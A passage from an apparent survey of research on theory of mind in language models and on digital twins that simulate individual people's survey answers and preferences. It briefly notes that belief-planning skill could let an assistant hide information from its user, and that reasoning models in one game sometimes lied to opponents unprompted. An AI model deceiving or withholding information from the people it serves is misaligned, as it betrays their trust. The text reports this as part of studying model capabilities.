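With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became almost perfect when the character was mistaken and much worse when the character was right. Its average score hardly changed, so it had mostly become more likely to treat characters as mistaken. The larger o1 improved with effort. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2026 study by Gong and colleagues in which accuracy on three other theory-of-mind tests tended to fall as models reasoned for longer, and limiting the reasoning's length tended to restore it.

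Ullman's objection therefore still applies to reasoning models, but for fewer kinds of story. The strongest models in these studies usually answer correctly when a label can't mislead anyone, but they are less reliable when a story closely resembles the standard test and the character isn't mistaken.

### Stories that models may have seen in training

Psychologists have published false-belief stories since the 1980s, and papers, textbooks and websites have repeated them, usually with the answers. The training data of a model trained on web text probably includes many of them. Keller and Eisenmann report that critics have raised this problem with the high scores Strachan and colleagues found for GPT-4, since many of the tests came from earlier publications.

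Contamination can take two forms. A model may have memorized a particular story and its answer, or it may have learned how such stories usually end. Changing the names and objects prevents the model from using a memorized answer, but a model trained on hundreds of stories in which someone moves an object while another person isn't looking can still answer a new one by analogy. Learning the usual ending can also cause errors, because that ending is wrong if the character sees the move.

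The simplest remedy for contamination is to write new stories, as Kosinski's assistants did. ToMBench, a test from 2024, has 2,860 new questions in English and Chinese on beliefs, desires, emotions and other mental states. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people. GPT-4 compared better with people in the study by Strachan and colleagues, and contamination may be part of the reason. But the two tests also contain different tasks, so comparing their scores can't show how much of the difference contamination explains.

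A better check would compare old and new stories of the same type and difficulty. If a model did much better on the old ones, it would probably have memorised some of them. If it did equally well on both, memorising particular stories would be unlikely to explain its success, but it might still have learned the pattern that such stories share. Once the new stories are published, later models may be trained on them too.

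Programs can produce new stories in larger numbers. ExploreToM, which Sclar and colleagues published in 2024, tracks each character's movements and what each has seen, and searches for stories that are hard for models. GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored only slightly above chance on these stories, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. Training on stories from the same program raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. The gain shows that models can learn the task, but also that practice on similar stories can greatly raise a score even if the training data contain none of the test questions.

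Researchers can check some open models for contamination directly. OLMo 2's training text is public, so anyone can search it for the 192 passages that Trott, Kouwenhoven and their colleagues used. Even without a search, memorisation alone can't easily explain why the larger OLMo 2 models did much worse on true-belief passages with "thinks" than on the matching false-belief ones, because a model that had memorised the answers would have done well on both.

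The companies behind GPT-5, Claude and Gemini don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether these models were trained on a test, a discussion of it, or thousands of artificial stories like it. High scores on published tests are therefore weak evidence that closed models have theory of mind. A model can't have memorized the exact answers to new stories, and putting the task in an unfamiliar format also makes it harder to succeed by recalling a pattern.

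### Answering questions and acting on the answers

In 2025, Riemer and colleagues argued that most tests measure only literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others think or will do, and not functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to those predictions. An assistant's ability to say what someone believes is of little use if it then ignores that belief. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives their example of an opponent in rock-paper-scissors who always plays rock. A person who notices this will play paper, but a language model might correctly predict rock and then play scissors.

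The same book describes a similar failure in a game where two players both want to make the same choice but prefer different options. People usually learn to take turns. GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate, but kept choosing its own preferred option. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing. The same kind of instruction helped GPT-4.1 in the inspection game.

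*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) measured both abilities in the same setting. The model and a teammate play against two opponents. Characters put objects into containers, move them, and walk in and out of the room. One player will then have to name what is in a container, and a right answer earns that player's team one point. Before that, the model can tell someone what is in a container, ask someone, or do nothing. Telling or asking loses half a point. If the teammate left before the object was moved, the model should tell them. If the teammate already has the right answer, telling them wastes half a point.

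The study tested 28 models released since May 2024. When models had to act without reasoning first, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while more recent ones matched people at judging what others knew. With reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on all the main tasks. The newest models tested, GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

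Ackerman then examined why some of the models failed when they couldn't reason first. In one version of the test, the models answered questions about the same scenarios instead of acting. In another, they still had to act, but the prompt listed what each player knew.

| What the model has to judge | Answers a question about it | Acts on it | Acts on it when the prompt lists what each player knows |
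|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a teammate's belief is true or false | 99.7% | 64.3% | 97.4% |
| Whether a teammate knows what is in the container | 95.0% | 89.3% | 98.1% |
| Whether the model itself knows | 61.5% | 53.2% | 91.9% |

The large gap between answering and acting in the top row is not a fair measure, because the questions covered only false beliefs, while the game also included true ones. The models' typical mistake was to tell a teammate something the teammate already believed, which questions about false beliefs can't reveal. The middle row is a fairer comparison, and its gap is only about 6 percentage points. The last column is stronger evidence, because these models could choose the right action once they had an accurate list of who knew what. Their main difficulty was therefore producing that list and using it in a single step.

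In the bottom row's scenarios, the model's own character sometimes leaves the room while others stay behind, so the contents of the container may have changed. Without reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at recognising this, and newer models did no better than older ones. When they could reason first, some recent models did as well as people. An assistant with the weakness seen without reasoning might check someone's calendar on Monday and treat it as current on Thursday.

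### Planning what other people will believe

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave models a harder task than working out what a character believes. The models had to make characters believe particular things by moving people and objects between rooms. One goal was for Olivia to be in the cafeteria, believing that a laptop was in the break room when it was at reception. A solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Harder goals combined up to three such requirements or involved beliefs about other people's beliefs.

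Of the 600 tasks, 440 required at least one false belief. Each task also had a question-and-answer version, in which the model read a story that achieved the goal and had to answer every question about it correctly. The table shows the results for the false-belief tasks.

| | Answered every question correctly | Achieved the goal by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
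| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| People | – | 55% |

Gemini and the two larger Claude models answered more than 80% of the question sets correctly but achieved fewer than half of the goals, which is the gap that Riemer and colleagues described. GPT-5 had no such gap and was the only model to outperform people.

For GPT-5, failing the questions was also a poor predictor of failing the plan. It failed 27% of the plans whose questions it had got wrong and 18% of those whose questions it had got right. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 69% and 48%. Slater and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may handle tasks better when they are posed as actions, because developers increasingly train models to act. Another possible reason is that the question-and-answer version asks about a story the researchers generated, while a model that is planning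 can choose a simpler route to the same goal.

The comparison with people is less secure. The 40 participants were online workers who had passed two practice tasks, and only one person attempted each task. The models worked in text, but the participants used a drag-and-drop display because people had done surprisingly badly with a text version in a pilot. People's results also varied less than GPT-5's between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception.

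The simulated characters are also much easier to predict than real people, because they go wherever the model sends them and believe exactly what they have observed. A real colleague might not notice the laptop, might guess that someone had moved it, or might refuse to go to the cafeteria. GPT-5's score shows that it can keep track of who has seen what and plan around it, but not that it knows what a particular person would notice or infer.

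A model can use the same skill to help the person it works for or to deceive them. A travel assistant, for example, might make sure that someone sees a flight delay, or hide it. In Ackerman's game, reasoning models sometimes lied to opponents without being prompted to, which the rules allowed, although the newest versions did so less than earlier ones. A high score on such tests doesn't show which beliefs a model would choose to give people.

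The gap between answering and acting is well documented for models released up to 2025, especially when they can't reason before they act. It was small or absent for GPT-5 in the planning test and for the best reasoning models in Ackerman's game. Both tests have simple, explicit rules about who knows what, so the gap could reappear in situations where this is less clear.

### Checking more than the final answer

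A model can also answer one question correctly and still be wrong about other beliefs in the same story. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly predict that Bob will look in the box, but wrongly say that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket, even though Bob didn't see her move it.

In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every character's relevant beliefs in a story. They scored the lists by F1, which is high only if a model includes most of the beliefs on a reference list and adds few that aren't on it. The best model scored 61.6 out of 100 on 895 stories. Models had particular trouble working out which facts each character knew or shared with others.

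Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists. The researchers chose it by comparing several models' lists with human lists for 21 stories. A model could lose points for including a reasonable belief that Claude had left out, so the score doesn't mean that 38% of the beliefs were wrong. The result is better evidence that models' accounts are incomplete by Claude's standard than that models fail to understand the stories.

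### Evidence from inside the models

Behaviour alone can't settle whether a model keeps a separate record of what a character believes. Researchers can look for such a record in open models, whose internal activity they can measure. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

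The researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the score is, for example, positive for stories in which a character's belief is true and negative for stories in which it is false. If the probe also works on new stories, the model's activity contains information about the belief in a simple form.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues used probes on the internal activity of two models of about 7 billion parameters. The probes detected both what the main character believed and what was true. When the researchers shifted the models' activity along the directions the probes had found, performance on theory-of-mind tasks changed, including on tasks the probes had not been trained for. Another team found that information about beliefs inside models became more reliable with model size and instruction tuning. But it also shifted with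 changes in wording that should not have mattered, which may be one source of the brittle answers.

The second step in Zhu and colleagues' experiment is important because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found an example in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. They gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In one model, a probe perfectly distinguished colour words that belonged to Anna's belief from those that belonged to reality. Yet the part of the activity at those words that controlled the model's answer encoded only the colour.

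Steele and colleagues copied small parts of the model's activity on one prompt into its activity on another. If a part copied from a "red" prompt changes the answer to a "blue" prompt to red, that part controls the colour. They used questions about beliefs to locate such a part, which they call a value slot, and it had nearly the same effect on questions about reality. The model seems to store real and believed colours in the same form, with no label to distinguish them.

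The model chooses between belief and reality later, when it processes the question. To find the activity behind this choice, Steele and colleagues took part of the model's activity from a prompt about a different object in a third colour, such as a green hat. When they copied a part linked to belief into a question that the model would have answered with the real colour, the model gave Anna's colour instead, and never green. The copied part therefore determined whose version the model reported, but did not pass on a colour of its own. They call this part a router. A separate router selects reality, and neither worked well in place of the other.

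Removing the routers confirmed that the models rely on them. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, removing the belief router reduced accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96% to zero, and removing the reality router reduced accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2%. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

The team also tested beliefs that the story doesn't state, using prompts in which two people paint a cup different colours and an observer sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter the observer saw changed the model's answer about the observer's belief in about 99% of cases. The model held the inferred colour in largely the same slot as a colour stated in the text.

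These experiments count against the view that all success on false-belief tests comes from matching surface patterns. The researchers varied the sentence order and always included two colours, so repeating the last colour or the only one would not work. At least in these models, answers about a character's belief depend on what the character saw and can differ from the facts.

The evidence covers a narrow range of models and tasks. The main experiments used open models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the answers were nearly always colours. These experiments did not test whether a model uses a belief to predict what someone will do or to decide what to do itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* proposes changing a model's internal record of a belief mid-game to see whether its next move changes, and reports no known attempt to do this. Outside researchers can't inspect the internal activity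 of closed models such as GPT-5, so the case that those models track beliefs depends on how they behave in new situations.

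## Predicting one person's answers from data about that person

To predict how a real person will answer a question, a model needs information about that person, such as an interview or a record of their past answers, whereas a false-belief story contains everything needed to work out what its characters think. A model that uses data about a person to simulate their answers is called a digital twin.

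### Accuracy without knowledge

A twin can look accurate without using any of its data about the person. Suppose 80 out of 100 people answer yes to a question. A predictor that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time, but it uses no information about individuals and is wrong about all 20 people who said no. A second predictor that does use such information might get 70 of the yes answers and 10 of the no answers right, which is also 80% accuracy.

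| Predictor | Right about the 80 who say yes | Right about the 20 who say no | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 80 | 0 | 80% | none |
| Uses information about each person | 70 | 10 | 80% | 0.38 |

If a fifth of people answer no to a question, a model that predicts yes for everyone is 80% accurate. A model that uses data about each person can be equally accurate while predicting no for some people, if half of those predictions are right. Only the second model distinguishes between people, because those it predicts will answer no are more likely to do so than people in general (50% versus 20%).

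To find out whether a twin knows anything about a person, researchers therefore need to compare it with the majority answer, or with a twin that has no personal information. They can also take one question at a time and measure how well the predictions correlate with the answers across people. If the answers and predictions follow normal distributions, a correlation of r means that the twin can tell which of two people gave the higher answer with probability

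1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where the arcsine is in radians. A correlation of 0 gives 50%, the same as a coin flip. A correlation of 0.2 gives 56%, and 0.5 gives 67%.

### Interviews with 1,052 people

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used a language model to simulate 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours on their life story, family, work, money, health and politics. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about Americans' backgrounds and opinions. They also took a personality test and played five games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

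GPT-4o read each participant's whole transcript and predicted which survey options that person had chosen. Its predictions matched 68.85% of the participants' answers. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 85%, the study's best-known result. Twins that had only demographic information reached a normalised accuracy of 71%.

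*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people's personalities, warns against reading the 85% as a raw rate of agreement. It also notes that the study tested twins only on questionnaires and set tasks, not on whether they could pass for the people they copy in conversation with someone who knows those people well.

A 2026 revision of the study dropped 27 of the 177 survey questions because the interview had asked nearly the same thing. It also added twins that ran on Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each twin matched people's answers to the remaining 150 questions.

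| Information about the person | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics and political views | 56.2% | 60.4% | 77% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 56.2% | 59.7% | 76% |
| The person's other survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% | 88% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% | 88% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 79.5% | 100% |

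Normalising also raises the score of a predictor that uses no data about individuals. On 132 of these questions, giving everyone the most common answer was right 57.2% of the time, and people repeated their own answers 78.8% of the time, so the majority answer has a normalised accuracy of 73%. Another measure is how much of the gap between those two rates each Claude twin closed. The twin given demographics closed 6% of the gap, the twin given the interview closed 51%, and the twin given both the interview and the survey closed 68%. By this measure, the interview made a much bigger difference than the normalised figures of 77% and 88% suggest.

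A high normalised score can hide a failure to predict how people differ. One survey question asks whether people would approve of a police officer hitting someone who had said vulgar things to the officer. The GPT-4o interview twins matched 94% of people's answers, for a normalised accuracy of 100%. But the correlation across people was −0.01, so the twins failed to predict who had answered differently from the rest. On marital status, which people usually mention when they talk about their lives, accuracy was 97% and the correlation was 0.96.

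Normalised accuracy can also exceed 100%, because a perfect predictor could match people's answers more often than people repeat them, as with annotators who disagree. If every question had two options and people's slips were independent, the formula for preference pairs would give a maximum raw accuracy of about 88%.

### What the interviews helped with

Park and colleagues estimate that participants stated the answer to about one in ten survey questions during their interviews, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, a twin can infer from general knowledge that they probably don't have a supervisor at work, even though the interviewer never asked.

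The interviews did not help predict choices in the money games, where people decided how much to give to a stranger, how much to trust one, and whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the five kinds of Claude twin had mean errors of 0.27 to 0.29, about the same as the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first choices by 0.21. In the trust game, people sent 68% of their money on average. The twins with both interviews and survey answers sent 52%, close to the 50% that Claude sent when it had no information about anyone.

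Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. An assistant that had read hours of opinions from the person it works for might also fail to predict how that person would act in such situations.

The participants may also have been easier to predict than most people, because the main analysis included only those who came back for the second round. Twins of 415 people who did not return were about 4 percentage points less accurate, although the benefit of having an interview and survey answers was nearly the same.

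Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people. They founded it after the study's design, data collection and first analyses, but before the revision.

### More information or a better model

Information about the person helped more than a newer model did. With either model, a twin given an interview was about 9 points more accurate than one given only demographics, and adding survey answers raised the gain to about 12 points. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 added about 4 points. GPT-4o with an interview was therefore 5 points more accurate than Claude Opus 5.5 with only demographics.

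Even those 4 points may not mean the newer model understood people better. GPT-4o often changed its prediction when researchers asked the same question again, which lowers the correlation between its predictions and people's answers. For questions with ordered options, the correlation across people was 0.51 with GPT-4o and 0.57 with Claude. Correcting for inconsistency in both the twins' and the people's answers raised these correlations to 0.65 and 0.66. Claude's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from steadier predictions. Averaging several GPT-4o predictions for each question would test this directly.

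Park and colleagues also tried a series of OpenAI models on 50 of the interviews, using the same prompt. Accuracy rose by 5 points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, which reached 70%, compared with 80% for the participants' own second answers. The gap between cheaper models and their full-size counterparts fell from 6.8 points for GPT-4o mini to 1.2 points for GPT-6 Luna. This is only indirect evidence about scale, but it suggests that using a more expensive model helps less than it used to. In their panel forecasts, Ziems and colleagues also expected accuracy for individuals to rise very slowly with computing power.

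Raising Claude's reasoning effort from medium to maximum left its accuracy at about 72% on 64 participants. Removing a random 80% of each interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, still well above the 60.4% for demographics. Much of the benefit of the interviews could therefore come from a conversation of under half an hour.

Park and colleagues also compared the twins with decision trees, an ordinary statistical method, trained to predict each survey answer from a person's other answers, personality test and demographics. The trees were right 72.6% of the time, almost the same as Claude with the interview and the survey answers. But they needed about 840 other people's answers to the question they were predicting. With 200 people's answers, they scored 69.8%, about the same as Claude with an interview alone, and with 25 they scored 57.6%. A language model's main advantage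 is that it can predict answers to a question nobody has answered yet.

The language model was also much better than decision trees at using the interviews. Decision trees trained on the transcripts, each converted into a list of numbers, were 61.6% accurate, slightly below the 62.1% that trees reached with demographics.

The most accurate predictor combined both approaches. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on other participants' interviews and answers, and it scored 75.2%, compared with 69.0% without fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned it with demographics as the only personal information, it scored 62.2%, so training on hundreds of other people did not make up for the lack of detailed information about the person being predicted.

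### Twin-2K-500 and its follow-up

The interview transcripts are private, so other researchers can't easily repeat this work. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) provide a public alternative in *Twin-2K-500*. They surveyed 2,058 Americans in four rounds, which took about two and a half hours per person in total. The 500 questions cover demographics, personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money, and classic experiments on biases in judgment.

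The researchers put most of the answers into the twins' prompts and kept the bias experiments and a set of purchase decisions for testing. The twins scored 72% on these, or 88% when divided by people's consistency with their own earlier answers. But this first test did not compare them with twins given only demographic information, so the 88% doesn't show how much the other answers helped.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made that comparison. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods, privacy and sharing news. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each participant's twin. Accuracy gave partial credit for near misses:

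accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| / range of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction that is off by one point scores 0.83.

| What GPT-4.1 had | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

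Using hundreds of extra answers did not make the twins significantly more accurate than using demographics alone, although it did raise the correlation, but only to 0.20. By the formula above, a twin with that correlation could identify which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with about 55% using demographics alone.

Correlation can rise without accuracy improving, because a twin may put people in the right order but get their ratings wrong. Peng and colleagues give an example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control as 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographics might predict 3 for both, while twins given full information might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

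Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, a DeepSeek model and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original survey, but the highest correlation, 0.23, came from the ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, did worse than GPT. Shortening each person's data to about a tenth of its length made little difference.

Even when estimating the group's average answer, the twins were typically about as far off as a survey of ten people.

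### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues group the twins' mistakes into five kinds. Park and colleagues later checked their own twins for the same problems, using Claude Opus 5.5 with both interviews and survey answers.

| Distortion | Twins in the 19 new studies | Twins with interviews and survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Closer to the model's default answers than to the person's | Matched the person 73% of the time and the default answer 64% |
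| Stereotyping | Closer to demographic twins than to the person | Matched the person 73% of the time and the demographic twin 69% |
| Uneven accuracy between groups | More accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics | Smaller gaps between political, education and income groups than with demographic twins |
| Ideological bias | More trusting of people and more favourable to technology | No clear partisan lean, but slightly too trusting of people |
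| Too much rationality | Knew facts that people didn't, and made fewer typical errors of judgment | No better than demographic twins in the money games |

The first two rows partly reflect how the researchers measured the problem. People's answers contain random variation that no twin can reproduce, so two sets of predictions can be closer to each other than either is to the person. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Cautious predictions should vary somewhat less than people's answers, as with the estimates for different societies, but the reduced variety becomes a problem when researchers use the twins to represent a population.

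The last row is harder to excuse, because a model that has learned a fact may fail to predict that a person doesn't know it. The twins also seemed to rely on published research. They showed the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected, in a classic experiment but not in a new one designed to test the same effect. They had probably learned the published result without learning when people behave that way.

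Claude was also worse than GPT-4o in some respects. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, twins given interviews typically exaggerated the effects by a factor of 5.2 with Claude and 3.3 with GPT-4o. Claude's survey answers varied less from person to person.

### Why both results can be right

Part of the apparent gap in ability between a normalised accuracy of 85% and a correlation of 0.20 comes from the measures used. Park and colleagues originally reported correlations across several questions for one person, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for one question.

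Suppose one person gives $1, $4 and $7 in three games and another gives $2, $5 and $8. If a model predicts $3, $6 and $9 for both, its predictions correlate perfectly with each person's choices because they correctly rank the games by how much people give. But the predictions are the same for both people, so they don't show which person is more generous.

In the money games, which twins did better with Claude depended on how the correlation was measured. Demographic twins had a higher correlation than interview twins across the five games (0.56 versus 0.48), but a lower one across people within each game (0.04 versus 0.11). Both within-game correlations were very low, compared with 0.44 between people's own choices two weeks apart.

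The choice of measure doesn't fully explain the gap. On survey questions with ordered answers, the interview twins' correlation across people was about 0.57, far above 0.20. The difference in models is unlikely to be the main reason, because the older GPT-4o reached 0.51 on the same questions. Using an interview rather than a questionnaire also seems to matter little, since the two worked equally well for the General Social Survey.

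A more likely reason is how closely the information about a person relates to the question. The General Social Survey covers family, work, religion and politics, topics that people had already talked about for two hours. The 19 new studies covered matters such as reactions to a particular news article, which the twins predicted from personality tests, reasoning puzzles and earlier choices.

An earlier test by Park and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave GPT-4o the survey and personality answers of 100 participants, without interviews, and left out only the answer it had to predict. It was right 64.3% of the time. When they also left out the answers to other questions in the same part of the survey, accuracy fell to 60.2%. The model still had most of each person's answers, but not the most relevant ones.

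A more direct test would be to ask the interviewed participants the questions from the 19 new studies. If their twins' answers also had correlations of about 0.20 with their own answers, the subject of the questions would be the main reason for the difference. For now, the two studies suggest that a model can predict a person's answers quite well on subjects they have talked about, but much less well in unfamiliar situations.

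### Right answers from people who don't exist

Researchers also use language models to simulate groups of respondents, known as silicon samples, from demographic descriptions. A silicon sample can match a population's distribution of answers on every question but contain nobody who answers like a real member of it. Suppose half of a population answers yes to two questions and the other half answers no to both. A simulation in which half the people answer yes then no, and the other half answer no then yes, gets the 50/50 split right on each question, even though nobody in the population gives either pair of answers.

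Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this problem using 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans. They compared complete sets of answers and found how far each real respondent was from the most similar simulated one. Their score, the respondent coverage gap, is

gap = distance to the nearest simulated person / distance to the nearest other real person

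Both distances are 95th percentiles over all real respondents, so the score mainly reflects people whom the simulation represents poorly. A score of 1 means the simulation covers people as well as another real sample would, and higher scores are worse.

| Source of the simulated respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
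| Statistical model of how answers go together | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately from its real distribution | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

All six language models did worse than a method that draws each answer separately and so ignores any connection between a person's opinions. The comparison favours the statistical methods, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the real answers. But even after they corrected the language models' answers to match the real distribution on each question, the language models did worse than the statistical model of how answers are related.

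Model size had no consistent effect. The largest open model, with 70 billion parameters, had the worst score on one survey and the best on the other. More advanced OpenAI and Google models improved three of the four scores, but none beat the statistical model of connected answers. Letting a model see all its earlier answers for a simulated person helped in every case. This made the simulated people more consistent but gave the model no new information about real people.

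The study shows that predicting how popular each answer is within a group isn't enough to reconstruct one person's combination of opinions. Its simulations had only demographic descriptions, so it doesn't show how well a digital twin given an interview with the person would do.

### Personality from social media posts

Many more people have written a lot online than have given a two-hour interview about their lives. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use a person's online writing to fill in a 60-question personality test as that person would. They used Facebook posts and personality scores from an older research dataset, and compared each model's answers with those it gave without the posts and with answers drawn from the general population's scores.

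The posts did not consistently improve the predictions. The models did best on people near the middle of each personality scale, where a guess close to the average is usually nearly right. For people with very high or very low scores, the models often predicted scores near the middle, or did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other.

A model can have a low average error without predicting how people differ. Suppose 60 people score 3 on a five-point personality scale, 20 score 2 and 20 score 4. Predicting 3 for everyone gives an average error of 0.4 points, but the prediction is wrong for everyone whose personality differs from the average.

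Giving the models more of a person's posts did not reliably reduce the error either. Di Cursi and colleagues then gave the models a person's actual personality scores instead of the posts, to check whether the questionnaire itself was the difficulty. GPT-4 was the best at giving answers that matched these scores, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. For GPT-4, at least, inferring someone's personality from their posts seems to be harder than turning known scores into answers.

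The study tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral, so newer models might predict more accurately from the same posts. But posts may contain less relevant information than an interview. An interviewer can ask a follow-up question when an answer is unclear, while a model reading old posts has only what the person chose to write.

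## Predicting one user's preferences and actions

Digital twins are mostly tested on questionnaires, but an assistant has to predict which answer its user would want or what that user will do next. Researchers test predictions of preferences on pairs of answers, and predictions of actions on logs of people's phone activity. As with digital twins, the most informative experiments compare predictions made with and without data about the user.

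### Answers that fit one user's criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tested reward models on 2,830 pairs of answers to questions about arts, lifestyle and society. Each question came from a different user and had a list of about five things that user wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered them and another that avoided them. For a user who wanted advice on talking to a supervisor, the first answer encouraged that conversation, while the second kept to technical matters.

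The researchers wanted the answers in each pair to differ only in how well they suited the user. Annotators rated the better-suited answers about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's criteria and the others about 1.5. The gap in general quality was much smaller. Ratings for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness averaged 4.9 to 5.0 for the better-suited answers and 4.3 to 4.7 for the others.

Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the answers, scored highest, with 75.94% on lifestyle questions. Larger reward models did not consistently score higher. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three subjects.

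| Reward model | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 | 66.9% (1B) | 66.8% (3B) | 68.5% (8B) |
| InternLM2 | 54.4% (1.8B) | 70.9% (7B) | 65.9% (20B) |
| R3 | 65.9% (4B) | 68.1% (8B) | 69.6% (14B) |
| mR3 | 65.7% (4B) | 66.0% (8B) | 63.8% (14B) |

These figures are weak evidence about how well larger models understand individuals, because the models received no information about the user. The figures measure how often a model can guess what a user wants from what people generally like. Some of the better answers may also be recognizable by their style. A simple classifier given only the frequency of common words such as "the" and "of" in each answer could distinguish better answers from worse ones 61% to 65% of the time. The classifier had trained on other answers from the benchmark, but the reward models had not, so the reward models may not have used the same differences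 in style.

Ma and colleagues also gave the reward models up to ten of the user's earlier posts, which lowered accuracy. When another model first turned the posts into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often rose slightly above its original level. The researchers then trained reward models to use the history directly. The history improved results in 12 of 15 comparisons for models with 8 billion parameters, but in only 5 of 15 for models with 3 billion.

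When given the user's actual criteria, Gemini chose correctly 98% to 99% of the time. Working out what the user wants therefore seems harder than recognising an answer that provides it. However, Gemini had written the answers from the same criteria, which makes its near-perfect score less surprising.

### Testing whether personalisation adds anything

A more direct test is to fit one model to a user's past choices, another to a different user's and a third to everyone's, then see which best predicts the first user's new choices. If the first model does no better than the second, it has learned only what the two users have in common.

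Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, ran this test with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The model represents each answer as a list of 4,096 numbers, e. The score that user u would give the answer is

score = e · V(w + δᵤ)

All users share V, a small set of directions in this space. The weights w describe what people generally like, and δᵤ describes how user u differs. The weights can be negative, so one user can like what another dislikes. Setting δᵤ to zero gives everyone the same preferences, so the resulting change in predictions shows how much δᵤ contributes.

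The researchers used real choices between chatbot answers from 1,029 of the 1,500 participants in PRISM and from a sample of 200 people in Community Alignment who typically made about 225 choices each. In both datasets, the direction fitted to a user predicted that user's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else.

On Community Alignment, the shared direction raised accuracy from 64% to 67%, but the personal part changed it by less than 0.1 percentage points. Personalisation didn't help even for people who had made at least 250 choices. For 60 new users, adjusting the shared direction to their first five choices lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points, and using 50 choices still lowered it by 0.5 points.

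The method can find individual preferences when they are strong and simple. With artificial users whose tastes conflicted, a user's own direction beat another user's by about 40 points. The researchers also planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with only 15 choices per user.

Real preferences may be weaker or more complicated. For example, someone might want short answers about cooking and long ones about medicine, which a single direction could miss. The reward model had also learned to predict general preferences, so its representation may leave out details that matter to particular users. This method found no useful individual differences in these data, but a different model or more detailed information about each person might reveal some.

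An earlier method had seemed to work much better because of a formatting error. Its code left brackets and quotation marks around the rejected answers but not the chosen ones, so the model could learn to tell them apart by the punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the error, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

### The user's history or just the topic

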